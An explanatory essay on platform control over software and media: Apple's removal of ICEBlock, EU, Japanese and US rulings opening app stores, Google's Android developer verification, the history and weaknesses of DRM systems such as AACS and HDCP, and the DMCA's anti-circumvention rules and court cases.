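ICEBlock let iPhone users report sightings of immigration agents. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, says Apple approved it in spring 2025 after three weeks of discussion and a legal review. On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said her office had contacted Apple "demanding that they remove ICEBlock" (Fortune, 2025), and Apple removed it the same day. *ICEBlock developer 'on the case' after Apple removes app from store* (Combs, 2025) quotes Apple's email to Aaron. In it, Apple cited information from law enforcement and said the app gave officers' locations, which "can be used to harm such officers individually or as a group".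 A deadly shooting at an immigration office in Dallas the month before had added to that fear.

Aaron objected that Apple's own Maps app lets drivers report speed checks. The software developer Michael Tsai (2025) wrote in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that the removal was consistent with Apple's past conduct. In 2011, after pressure from senators, Apple banned apps that shared the locations of drink-driving checkpoints. Tsai knew of no law against either kind of app. Installed copies of ICEBlock kept working, but users could not update them or move them to a new phone. ICEBlock had no website or Android version that they could use instead.

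Aaron sued federal officials that December. Sher Tremonte's *Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf, accuses Bondi of using state power to get the app removed. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government settled with the makers of Eyes Up, another app about immigration enforcement, after a judge found that the government's demands had probably violated the First Amendment. According to *VICTORY*, the announcement by the free-speech group FIRE, officials agreed to end the pressure permanently. The settlement does not prevent Apple from refusing an app for its own reasons.

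### What courts and regulators have opened

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival app stores since March 2024. iPhone owners in the EU can install these stores, and can install some developers' apps directly from a website. Apple still approves each store, and every app must pass its notarization check, as on the Mac. In July 2025 Apple withdrew approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app in the store AltStore PAL, citing sanctions rules. Rival stores need a signature from Apple, their competitor, much as Linux developers need Microsoft to sign the shim bootloader.

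Apple also kept the right to charge developers, and its first European terms included a fee of €0.50 a year for each installation beyond the first million. The developer of a commercial app with 3 million users could therefore owe €1 million a year, even if the app was free to download. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for a separate restriction on developers telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. By August 2026 the dispute appeared to be over, according to *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026).

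Japan's smartphone law took full effect on 18 December 2025. Apple opened iPhones there to other app stores but requires notarization of the apps those stores distribute. It also announced a 5% commission on digital sales in those apps.

In the United States, the game maker Epic sued both Apple and Google. It lost most of its case against Apple in 2021, so Apple did not have to allow rival stores, but the judge ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them. On a $10 item, a developer would pay Apple $2.70 and a card processor perhaps 60 cents, which is more than Apple's usual $3 commission. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on such purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but said Apple could charge some commission.

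The rate is still in dispute. Apple proposed 15% in August 2026, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has since asked the Supreme Court not to let Apple escape the lower court's orders (Gedlu, 2026, *EFF to Supreme Court*).

Epic did better against Google. A jury found in December 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution. The judge ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and share its catalogue with them, and an appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. That November, Epic and Google proposed a settlement with lower fees and an easier way to install rival stores that Google has approved.

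Good figures on the use of alternative stores are scarce. Epic counted 29 million installations of its mobile store by the end of 2024, but that figure combines iPhones in the EU with Android phones worldwide. Setapp, one of the first alternative iPhone stores, closed its mobile version in February 2026. Apple's warnings seem to have put many people off. Epic said that 65% of the iPhone owners who began installing its store gave up, and that the share fell to about 25% after Apple shortened the process in 2025. Epic has an interest in blaming Apple, but it is hard to explain such a large drop without the change to Apple's installation screens.

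### Android developer verification

In August 2025, while courts were opening app stores, Google announced Android developer verification, a new condition for apps distributed outside its own store. Developers normally give Google their legal name, address and contact details, show government identification and pay $25. They also list each app's identifier and prove that they hold the private key that signs it, without handing over the key. When somebody installs the app, a service on the phone checks whether Google has a matching registration.

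Android's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for Google-certified phones running Android 7 or later. So far it covers seven stores, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi's GetApps. The worldwide rollout starts with the same seven in January 2027. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that it will extend to every source, including files from websites, over the following months.

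Developers who don't want to register fully, and users who want their apps, have these options:

| Route | Developer's identification | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full registration | Usually a government document | None |
| Limited account for students and hobbyists | An email address | 50 devices |
| Advanced flow on the phone | None | One-time set-up with a 24-hour wait |
| Android Debug Bridge (ADB) | None | Usually needs a computer |

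Google first set the limit for hobbyists at 20 devices and raised it to 50 by November 2026. That is enough for a school class or a family, but a popular app would exceed it within a day.

To use the advanced flow, the phone's owner opens the developer options, turns on the setting that allows apps from unverified developers, unlocks the phone again and confirms that nobody is pressuring her. She then restarts the phone, waits 24 hours, and allows such apps for either seven days or indefinitely (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Installing apps through ADB, a tool for sending commands to the phone, involves no wait.

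The delay makes sense as a defence against one common fraud, in which a caller posing as a bank tells a customer to install a "security app" at once and stays on the line until she has done it. The restart interrupts the call, and by the next day she may have spoken to a relative or her real bank.

### The malware evidence and the objections

Google's main evidence is its finding of "over 90 times more malware" from sideloaded sources than on Google Play (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). Even if the true ratio is much lower, sideloading is plainly riskier. But Forsythe, who manages the programme at Google, doesn't say whether the figure counts apps or installations. The figure also doesn't measure how much registration would reduce malware. That depends on how many criminals are repeat offenders and how easily they can get new identities.

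Suppose a gang steals $500 from each victim and pays $200 for a borrowed identity and the registration fee. That $200 is 2% of the gang's $10,000 takings if Google blocks its app after 20 victims, but 40% of its takings if Google blocks the app after one. Before Google required registration, the gang could make a new signing key for free. Registration therefore makes starting again more expensive, but it cuts the gang's profits substantially only if Google also detects malware quickly.

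*Your phone is about to stop being yours*, a page from the Keep Android Open campaign against the registration rule, argues that showing identification doesn't make code safer. Google's malware scanner already checks apps regardless of who wrote them, and malware authors can register while dissidents often can't. The point about code is correct, but it doesn't address Google's argument about repeat offenders.

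F-Droid, a store with thousands of free and open-source apps, has called the rule an "existential" threat. It often builds apps from their source code and signs them itself. It says it can't force volunteer developers to register with Google, and that registering their apps under its own name would amount to taking them over. Google has published a guide for open-source stores and says registration takes less than ten minutes. That helps developers who are willing to register, but it doesn't solve F-Droid's problem with apps whose developers refuse or no longer work on them.

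According to Google, registered apps make up over 99% of Android installations. This is reassuring for most users but a poor guide to the effect on F-Droid, because the figure counts installations rather than apps. Hundreds of specialised apps could disappear from ordinary use with little effect on the percentage.

Device owners can opt out of the rule through the advanced flow, which has been available since August 2026. An owner who chooses "indefinitely" has to go through it only once. Keep Android Open, whose page still described the flow as unreleased, is therefore wrong to say that the rule covers every device "with no opt-out". It makes a similar mistake when it says the update "irrevocably blocks" people from running the software they choose.

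The campaign has a better case when it calls the flow a deterrent. If a few warning screens made most people abandon Epic's store, a restart and a day's wait will probably stop many more. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a poll in which 82% of respondents called the flow overkill or said it made Android less open, but the respondents were readers of an Android enthusiasts' site. Google can also change the terms later. It began installing the checking service automatically on most Android phones in June 2026, and the campaign warns that Google could tighten or remove the flow without a new version of Android.

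Phone owners can avoid the registration rules more completely by using an operating system that Google hasn't certified. LineageOS, a volunteer-built version of Android, doesn't include the service, and its developers say they would disable it if Google moved it into another component. They consider the aim of reducing malware reasonable but have signed the campaign's petition (Sharma, 2026, *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*). Switching to LineageOS requires a phone with an unlockable bootloader, and the phone may then fail the attestation checks in the owner's banking app.

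### Checking the app or its author

App reviewers can stop a bad app before anyone installs it, even if its developer has no previous offences. But they can also reject a lawful app because of its subject, and they have trouble with apps that change their behaviour after approval. Developer registration involves no judgement about the app, so Google doesn't have to decide whether an app like ICEBlock is acceptable before people can install it. Registration doesn't prevent a first offence, but it lets Google block all of an offender's apps at once.

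Apple's record suggests that registration alone has a limited effect on fraud. Apple requires both registration and review, yet it closed 192,702 developer accounts for fraud in 2025, though it doesn't say how many were free accounts.

Registration rules also exclude anonymous developers by design, apart from exceptions such as Google's limited accounts. Reviewers can examine code without knowing who wrote it, so a store that relies on review could in principle accept anonymous apps, although Apple's doesn't. A Russian who writes a VPN app can today publish it on a website under a false name, and any Android owner can install it. Once the registration rule covers apps from websites, he can either give Google his name, which a court or government might demand, or limit the app to 50 devices. Otherwise his users will need ADB or the advanced flow, whose one-day wait may be too long for someone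 who needs a VPN during a sudden block.

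## Copy protection and its leaked keys

Digital rights management (DRM) controls what customers do with the films, music and books they have paid for, whereas the checks in app stores and games consoles control which programs a device runs. A studio can encrypt a film so that nobody can watch it without a key, but a customer's player must contain that key for her to watch the film at home. The studio wants to keep the key from her, even though she owns the player. The manufacturer therefore has to hide the key inside the player and hope that nobody finds it.

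### One copy is enough

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Peter Biddle of the Palladium project, Paul England and two other Microsoft engineers argued that hidden keys would not keep popular works from spreading. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from swapping discs with friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some buyers of any popular work will obtain it in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link these people. On these assumptions, one successful copy can supply everyone.

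Suppose a film sells a million copies, and one buyer in 100,000 is able and willing to extract it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. If a better lock reduces such buyers to one in a million, the chance that the film stays protected is still only 37%. The lock has to defeat all but about one buyer in ten million to raise that chance to 90%.

Some copy protection fails more completely, because a method that breaks it on one player works on every player of that type. Biddle and colleagues called this "break once, break everywhere" and gave the DVD's encryption as an example. A program that removed the encryption was published in 1999 and spread around the world, but DVDs still sold extremely well.

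The engineers concluded that sellers had to compete with the darknet on convenience and price. A customer can do as much with an ordinary MP3 file from a shop as with a pirated one. If the shop locks the file, the paid version becomes the worse product, so a stronger lock may reduce sales. But the engineers thought even weak DRM would be highly effective if people could copy only from a few friends, because most groups of friends would not include anyone able to break it. Slow connections also gave films some protection in 2002, but broadband has since removed it.

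### How Blu-ray revokes a player

The companies behind the DVD's high-definition successors, Blu-ray and HD DVD, wanted to be able to withdraw a player's keys after a leak. Their system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), has to work with players that never go online, so each disc carries the necessary information in a media key block. A player uses its device keys to extract a media key from this block, and the media key unlocks the keys to the film.

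*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, by Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2001), describes the method AACS uses to exclude players. In a small example, eight players sit at the ends of a branching tree. The trunk splits into one branch for players 1 to 4 and another for players 5 to 8, each branch splits into pairs, and each pair splits into single players. The simplest method gives every branching point a key, which all the players beyond it share. A disc that excludes player 3 then needs three encrypted copies of the media key: one for players 1 and 2, one for player 4, and one for players 5 to 8. With about four billion players, excluding one could take 32 copies.

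The subset-difference method instead has a key for each group of the form "everyone on this branch except those on that smaller branch". Every player except number 3 can compute the key for "everyone except 3", so one encrypted copy is enough.

| Revoked players | Groups that can extract the media key | Encrypted copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–8 except 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 | 2 |
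| 1 and 3 | 1–8 except 1–4; 1–2 except 1; 3–4 except 3 | 3 |

Revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 copies. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the body that runs the system, gives an average of 1.28 copies per revoked player. Each copy is 16 bytes, so after 1,000 revocations they would occupy about 20 kB of a disc that holds at least 25 GB. If the revoked players are next to each other on the tree, such as all those from one manufacturer, a single copy may be enough to exclude them.

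A player belongs to a huge number of these groups, but it doesn't have to store a key for each. A one-way function turns the secret at one branching point into the secrets further along the branch, and nobody can practically run it backwards. In the full tree, player 3 stores secrets for three places that branch off its own path: the branch for players 5 to 8, the pair 1 and 2, and player 4. From these it can compute the key for "everyone except 7", but not the key for "everyone except 3". It needs similar secrets for each smaller branch it belongs to. With N players, each one stores

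½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1

keys. That is 7 for eight players and 529 for N = 2³², or about four billion. According to a reader's comment on Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), real players store only 253, because AACS divides the tree into 512 smaller ones.

### The number that everyone posted

The mathematics of AACS was sound, but some of its keys were in programs on ordinary PCs, whose owners can inspect the memory. In December 2006 a programmer showed that he could extract the keys to HD DVD films while a software player was running. In February 2007 someone published a more general key that opened practically all AACS discs released up to then.

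AACS LA's lawyers demanded that websites remove the leaked key, citing the American ban on circumventing copy protection. The news site Digg complied on 1 May 2007, but its users reposted the key so many times that Digg stopped removing it the same day. People printed the key on T-shirts and put it in songs, and within days it appeared on hundreds of thousands of web pages. Far more people heard of the key through the takedown campaign than had read the original forum posts.

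AACS LA revoked the leaked keys as the system was designed to do, by issuing a new media key block that excluded them. Customers with the affected software had to install an update before they could play new films. But around the time the first discs with the new block went on sale in May, somebody published a key that decrypted them too.

The new block cannot protect discs already in people's homes, because the factory presses the block into the disc. If player 3's keys leak, next month's discs can carry a media key that every player except 3 can extract, but player 3 can still extract the key from last month's discs. Revocation therefore limits a leak to films already released, which stay unprotected permanently.

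Revocation can also affect customers who have leaked nothing. A PC's disc drive stores the most recent list of revoked playback programs it has read, and checks a program against that list before working with it. When a customer inserts a new disc, the drive may read a longer list and then block her old program, even for films it played the day before.

To revoke a player, AACS LA must also know whose keys leaked. Naor and colleagues proposed a way for investigators to work this out from a pirate player. The investigators give the player test messages that only some of the legitimate keys can open, and narrow down the suspects by repeatedly splitting them roughly in half. This doesn't help if a pirate keeps the device keys secret and releases only the decrypted film.

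### The secret behind the video cable

After decrypting a film, a player sends it to a screen. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the picture in the cable between them and lets the player check that the screen is licensed. An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC, issues the keys.

In the original version, every device had a public key and a private key, and the licensing company made the private keys from a secret table of numbers, called a matrix. The real matrix had 40 rows and 40 columns, but two of each are enough to show how it worked. Let the secret matrix be

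S = [3 5; 5 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The matrix is symmetric, since the number in row 1, column 2 equals the one in row 2, column 1. Give a player the public key (1, 2) and a television the public key (3, 1). The licensing company multiplies each row by the public key and adds the results:

Player's private key: (3×1 + 5×2, 5×1 + 2×2) = (13, 9)

Television's private key: (3×3 + 5×1, 5×3 + 2×1) = (14, 17)

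The two devices exchange public keys, and each combines its own private key with the other's public key. The player computes 13×3 + 9×1 = 48, and the television computes 14×1 + 17×2 = 48. They can now derive an encryption key from this shared secret number. The results match for any pair of public keys v and w because (Sv)·w = (Sw)·v whenever S is symmetric.

The scheme is weak because it uses only multiplication and addition, so every private key reveals equations about the matrix. In the example, the two devices' keys are enough to work out the whole matrix. In *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues warned in 2001 that the keys of 40 suitable devices would reveal the real matrix after a few seconds of calculation. Forty devices chosen at random would be suitable about 30% of the time, and a random 50 would almost always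 include a suitable set. Manufacturers could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so each already had far more than an attacker needed.

Anyone with the matrix can also forge device keys. In the example, a forger who picks the public key (2, 3) can compute the matching private key, (21, 16). The forger combines that with the television's public key to get 21×3 + 16×1 = 79, and the television gets 14×2 + 17×3 = 79. HDCP had a blocklist, but if the licensing company blocked (2, 3), the forger could choose another key. Real public keys consist of 20 ones and 20 zeros, which allows about 138 billion keys, and a forged key works exactly like a licensed one. A leaked AACS device key, by contrast, exposes only the players that share it, and AACS LA can stop those players from playing future discs.

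HDCP's designers had told Crosby and colleagues that they wanted a circuit with fewer than 10,000 logic gates, to keep it cheap. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard, secure methods would have needed fewer than 30,000, and recommended abandoning the scheme. The industry went ahead, and five years later Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* found no sign that the warning had changed Hollywood's plans.

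The matrix appeared on the internet in September 2010. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* dates the first reports to 14 September and Intel's confirmation to 16 September. Many people assumed an insider had leaked it, but segher and Wanda said in *The master key*, a talk at a hacker conference in December 2024, that they had derived it themselves. If so, they did what the 2001 paper had warned of.

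Intel told reporters that it expected HDCP to continue as before and would use its legal options against unauthorised devices, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The computer scientist Edward Felten also expected little to change for consumers. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, he called HDCP "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market" and said large manufacturers would keep buying licences whether or not the encryption worked. His view helps explain why the industry could tolerate a flaw it had known about for nine years.

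A redesigned version, HDCP 2.0, already existed. Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) dates it to October 2008. The redesign uses standard encryption and gives each receiver its own key pair, with a certificate signed by the licensing company. A forger can't derive one receiver's private key from another's or sign new certificates, so the blocklist can work.

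Version 2 also requires the screen to answer a challenge within 7 milliseconds, to prevent anyone from relaying the film to a distant receiver. A signal in optical fibre travels about 1,400 km in that time, so the round trip limits the screen to about 700 km away, even if it computes the answer instantly. *Reposted* (2012), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, described flaws in this test and in the way version 2.1 stored keys for later use. The licensing company corrected both in version 2.2.

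### What paying customers lost

Ordinary CD players can't decrypt anything, so record companies had to leave the music on CDs unencrypted. In 2005 Sony BMG tried to stop customers from copying its CDs on computers by adding software to the discs. When a customer put one of these CDs into a PC, Windows could start the software automatically. XCP, one of the two systems Sony BMG used, installed a component that hid XCP's files from the user and from most security software.

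The security researcher Mark Russinovich found the hidden software on his own computer and described it publicly on 31 October 2005. The software hid every file whose name began with a certain string of characters, so malware authors could hide their own files by naming them that way, and within two weeks some had. Sony BMG's first removal tool opened another security hole. Lawsuits followed, and the company recalled millions of discs. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Halderman and Felten found flaws in both systems that weakened the copy protection as well as customers' security. People who illegally downloaded the same albums as MP3 files did not get the hidden software.

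To play Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K version of Blu-ray, officially on a PC, customers needed a suitable drive, licensed software, a screen connection with HDCP 2.2 and a processor with Intel's SGX, the protected memory in which the software kept its keys. PCs with AMD processors never qualified. Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation, which reached desktop PCs in 2021. Customers who replaced an older PC with one of these could no longer play their discs on it with the licensed software, even with the same drive, though stand-alone players still worked.

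Intel had reasons to drop SGX. Researchers had repeatedly broken its protection, and few consumer programs used it. But the film companies had made their discs depend on a component that another company could withdraw. Pirated copies of Ultra HD discs had been circulating since 2017, and those files play on any sufficiently fast PC.

### Streaming

Streaming services can revoke a device more effectively than disc publishers can, because the device requests a key from a server every time a customer starts a film. If somebody has extracted the device's secrets, the server can refuse to send it keys for any film in the catalogue, including old ones. The service can't recall copies that people have already made.

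Google's Widevine, one of the main streaming DRM systems, distinguishes between devices that decrypt video in protected hardware and those that do so in ordinary software. Services often send lower-resolution video to devices that decrypt in software. On some phones, unlocking the bootloader also lowers the resolution, so a customer who installs another operating system may pay for high definition without receiving it.

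A service can also put an invisible mark in each customer's copy, so that it can trace a leaked film to an account. Biddle and colleagues thought this more practical than building detectors into every player, because only the publisher needs to know how to read the mark. They warned that people could combine several copies to damage the marks.

Copies of new streaming films still often reach pirate sites within hours of release. Subscription services have thrived anyway, and Netflix had more than 300 million subscriptions at the end of 2024. This fits the darknet paper's prediction that sellers would have to compete on convenience and price. A subscriber can start a film on her television in seconds, without searching for a working file or risking malware.

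DRM probably helps protect subscriptions. Without it, a customer could pay $15 for one month, save 50 films with a few clicks and cancel. DRM can prevent this even if experts can break it, as long as saving films is more trouble for most customers than paying for another month. Most customers have no expert friend to do it for them. Studios have generally refused to license their films to services without DRM, so no large service has tested how well it would do without it.

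Music comes closer to a test of whether DRM matters commercially. Apple's store stopped locking songs in 2009, and nearly every popular song is available as an unprotected file or CD. The world's recorded-music revenue still roughly doubled between 2014 and 2024, mainly because of subscriptions. Music services do lock the songs that subscribers save for offline listening, but their success can't depend on keeping copyable versions out of circulation. The comparison with film is imperfect. People replay songs for years but watch most films once, so it is more tempting to subscribe to a film service for a month, save copies and cancel. Even so, the comparison suggests that streaming succeeded mostly because of convenience and price, and that DRM's contribution was modest.

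Netflix has also succeeded with a control that needs no lock on the customer's device. In 2023 it began restricting password sharing in most of its markets, using checks on its own servers, and it gained almost 30 million subscriptions that year. Some of that growth came from its cheaper ad-supported plan, which it had launched a few months earlier.

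## Laws against breaking digital locks

Since one leaked key or program could undo a lock for everybody, film and record companies asked governments to ban unlocking programs as well as the act of breaking a lock. Such a law can keep shops and other businesses that can be identified and sued from selling tools that use a leaked key, even though it can't stop an anonymous programmer from posting the key.

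In December 1996, negotiators at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, agreed on a copyright treaty. Article 11 requires members to provide "adequate legal protection" against circumvention (getting round a lock). Congress put this into American law in 1998 as section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

### What section 1201 forbids

The law, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*, treats two kinds of lock differently. An access control, such as the encryption on a DVD, keeps people from opening a work. A copy control lets them open it but limits what they can do with it, for example by stopping them from saving a song they are streaming.

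| Lock | Breaking it | Supplying a tool or service to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Copy control | Not forbidden by section 1201, though the copying may infringe copyright | Forbidden |

A tool is illegal if it is designed mainly for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention.

A person can break this law without copying anything. Someone who buys a DVD and watches it on a Linux PC with an unlicensed player circumvents an access control, even if she makes no copy to keep or share. American copyright law allows "fair use" of works without permission for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Fair use is a defence to a claim of copying, but courts have generally not accepted it as a defence to breaking a digital lock.

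A copyright owner can sue for its actual losses or for $200 to $2,500 per act or device. A shop that sold 1,000 unlocking chips could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million, even if its customers never copied a game. Criminal penalties reach five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, but they apply only to people who break the law wilfully and for commercial or financial gain, so a hobbyist who unlocks her own console risks a lawsuit but not prison. *Disenshittification Nation* (Doctorow, 2026) wrongly describes the criminal penalties as applying to anyone who bypasses an access control, whatever the reason.

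Section 1201 arguably goes further than the WIPO treaty requires. Article 11 concerns locks that authors use to exercise their rights and that restrict acts neither the author nor the law permits. Under that wording, a country could comply by punishing only circumvention that leads to infringement.

Article 6 of the European Union's 2001 Copyright Directive also bans both breaking digital locks and the tools for doing so. In a 2014 case about devices that let Nintendo consoles run unapproved software, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law protects only proportionate locks. It told the national court to look at how often customers actually used the devices for lawful purposes.

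### Exemptions that expire

Congress expected the access ban to block some lawful uses, so it set up a review every three years. Anyone can petition for an exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, consults the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

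The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) published the results of the ninth review in October 2024. Owners kept the right to jailbreak their phones, that is, to remove the lock that blocks unapproved apps, and film-makers and teachers kept the right to take clips from encrypted discs. New exemptions covered repairing commercial kitchen equipment, such as ice-cream machines, and accessing the data that vehicles record about their own operation. The Office refused an exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, mainly because the researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control of their own services and accounts, not from section 1201.

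The tenth review is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one exemption. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The results will apply from October 2027. One proposal would let owners jailbreak smart televisions to remove software that identifies what they watch.

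The Copyright Office renewed every repair exemption except the one for medical devices, which device makers and entertainment trade groups oppose. An appeals court rejected a challenge to this exemption on 1 September 2026, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that it considered such repairs fair use. Eight weeks later, the Office said new evidence from opponents "may cast uncertainty" on its earlier findings (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*). The exemption stays in force until October 2027, but repair companies must now argue for it again from the beginning.

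The people who make these decisions may also change. In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register of Copyrights a presidential appointee, according to *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026).

A successful petition exempts only the act of breaking the lock, so the ban on tools still applies. Suppose a million people want to install an app that their phones' manufacturer has rejected, and 100 of them know how to break the lock. The exemption lets those 100 jailbreak their own phones, but it is no defence if one of them sells a jailbreaking program to the others. The Librarian can't exempt tools because Congress didn't give the office that power.

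Some permanent exceptions in the law do cover tools. For example, a programmer may make and share tools to bypass a lock if her own program needs them to work with another program, but only for that purpose. Most owners who want to jailbreak a phone therefore rely on free programs from hobbyists, who are often anonymous or abroad. An owner without technical skills has to trust a stranger's program with everything on her phone, when a reputable company might have sold her a safer one.

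### Film discs, garage doors and a game world

The first major case concerned the 1999 program that removed DVD encryption. The hacker magazine *2600* posted it on its website, and eight film studios sued. In Universal v. Corley (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that barred the magazine from posting the program or linking to it. The judges agreed that computer code is speech, but upheld the order because the law targeted what the program does when run, regardless of the ideas its code expresses. They also held that fair use doesn't entitle anyone to copy a film in the most convenient way, since a critic could still film the screen. By then the program was widely available online, so the ruling mostly restrained publishers who used their own names.

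Other manufacturers soon invoked the law to protect products that had little to do with copyright. Chamberlain made garage-door openers whose remote controls sent a different code each time, and Skylink sold a universal remote that bypassed this. In Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink. The court held that people who had bought an opener were entitled to use the software inside it, and that section 1201 applies only when the circumvention is reasonably related to copyright infringement. The judges reasoned that otherwise any manufacturer could ban competing accessories by adding a little software and a simple lock to its product.

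Lexmark's printers ran a calculation with a chip in each toner cartridge and rejected cartridges that gave the wrong answer. Static Control sold chips that passed this check. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2004), the Sixth Circuit lifted an order against those chips because the calculation didn't control access to the printer's program, which anyone who owned the printer could read directly from its memory. This was a narrower victory for competitors than Chamberlain, because a manufacturer can avoid the same outcome by encrypting the program.

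In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the Ninth Circuit declined to follow Chamberlain. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard's Warden software looked for such programs and shut out players who used them, and MDY designed Glider to evade it. The court found that Glider's users had broken Blizzard's terms but had not infringed its copyright. It still held MDY liable because Warden controlled access to the live game world that players see and hear while connected to Blizzard's servers. The judges pointed out that the access provisions don't mention infringement.

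The Ninth Circuit's reading is closer to the wording of the law, but the reading in Chamberlain gives more sensible results for garage door openers. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, so the outcome can still depend on where a company is sued.

In Green v. Department of Justice, two engineers argued that section 1201 violates the First Amendment. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, wanted to study and write about the security of locked devices. Andrew Huang wanted to sell a device that bypasses HDCP, the encryption in video cables, so that people could record and edit what they watch. In 2022 an appeals court refused to suspend the law for them, after the government conceded that Green's planned book would be legal. In 2024 the same court rejected their challenge to the law as a whole, holding that many uses of the ban involve no speech and that the exemption process is not a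 system of censorship. Someone with a stronger speech claim could still challenge a particular use of the law.

### Security research

In September 2000 a music-industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, invited the public to attack its watermarks for music files. Edward Felten and his colleagues defeated most of them and wrote a paper. In April 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America warned the team by letter that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew the paper from a conference and then went to court. The association said it had never intended to sue, and Felten's team presented the work that August.

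Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, worked for ElcomSoft, which sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. The program was legal in Russia, but ElcomSoft also sold it to Americans over the internet. FBI agents arrested Sklyarov in July 2001, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas, and he spent about three weeks in jail. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002.

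Some researchers withheld their findings as a result. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced in August 2001 that he had found a way to recover HDCP's master key but would not publish it, because he feared being prosecuted or sued when he travelled to the United States. But Crosby and colleagues published a similar attack that year. The Sony BMG case gives clearer evidence of harm. Halderman and Felten knew about the hidden software on the company's CDs about a month before Russinovich exposed it, but they were still consulting lawyers about the DMCA while people continued to put the discs into their PCs.

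The law had narrow exceptions for security work from the start. The one for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, and the one for encryption research requires at least an attempt to get the copyright owner's permission. A broader exemption took effect in 2016 and has grown since. It now covers good-faith research on a device that the researcher acquired lawfully or has the owner's permission to study, if she takes care to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve security. Gayed lists it among the exemptions the Office intends to renew. It is an improvement, but it still has to be renewed every three years and doesn't let a researcher distribute a tool.

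### The rights-holders' case

Rights-holders argue that they would have been much slower to sell films and music digitally if anyone could have sold tools to break the locks. The law kept some of these tools out of American shops, which supports their argument. 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software through ordinary retailers until courts ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed that year. In 2009 a judge blocked a similar product from RealNetworks. Without section 1201, PC makers might well have included a button for copying rented films, which would have removed the inconvenience that DRM depends on.

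Canada's experience counts against the strongest version of this argument. Netflix began streaming there in September 2010, two years before Canada banned circumvention. Defenders can reply that Netflix was extending an American service to a smaller neighbour, and that American law already kept most mainstream companies from selling copying tools. The law probably did help film distribution, but most of that help came from the bans on tools, since rights-holders have rarely sued individuals for breaking the locks on their own discs. A ban limited to tools for infringement would probably keep much of the benefit, though courts would have to decide how to treat tools with both lawful and unlawful uses.

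### Campaigns for repeal

American trade negotiators spread these laws to other countries. According to Doctorow, Canada passed its version in 2012 under the threat of US tariffs, after a public consultation in which 6,138 people opposed it and 53 supported it. President Trump has since imposed tariffs anyway. *Trump's tariffs open the door to repealing anti-circumvention laws, says 'Enshittification' author* (Osman, 2025) reports that Doctorow therefore urged Canada to repeal the ban in retaliation. In January 2026 he told senior technology staff from Canada's federal ministries that the country could earn tens of billions of dollars by selling tools that unlock American products. By July he was calling on readers to "jailbreak Canada", according to *Digital elbows up* (Soltys, 2026). *The Post-American Internet?* (Jatan) quotes him making a similar proposal to the EU, that it repeal article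 6 so that a European company could sell iPhone jailbreaks to the world.

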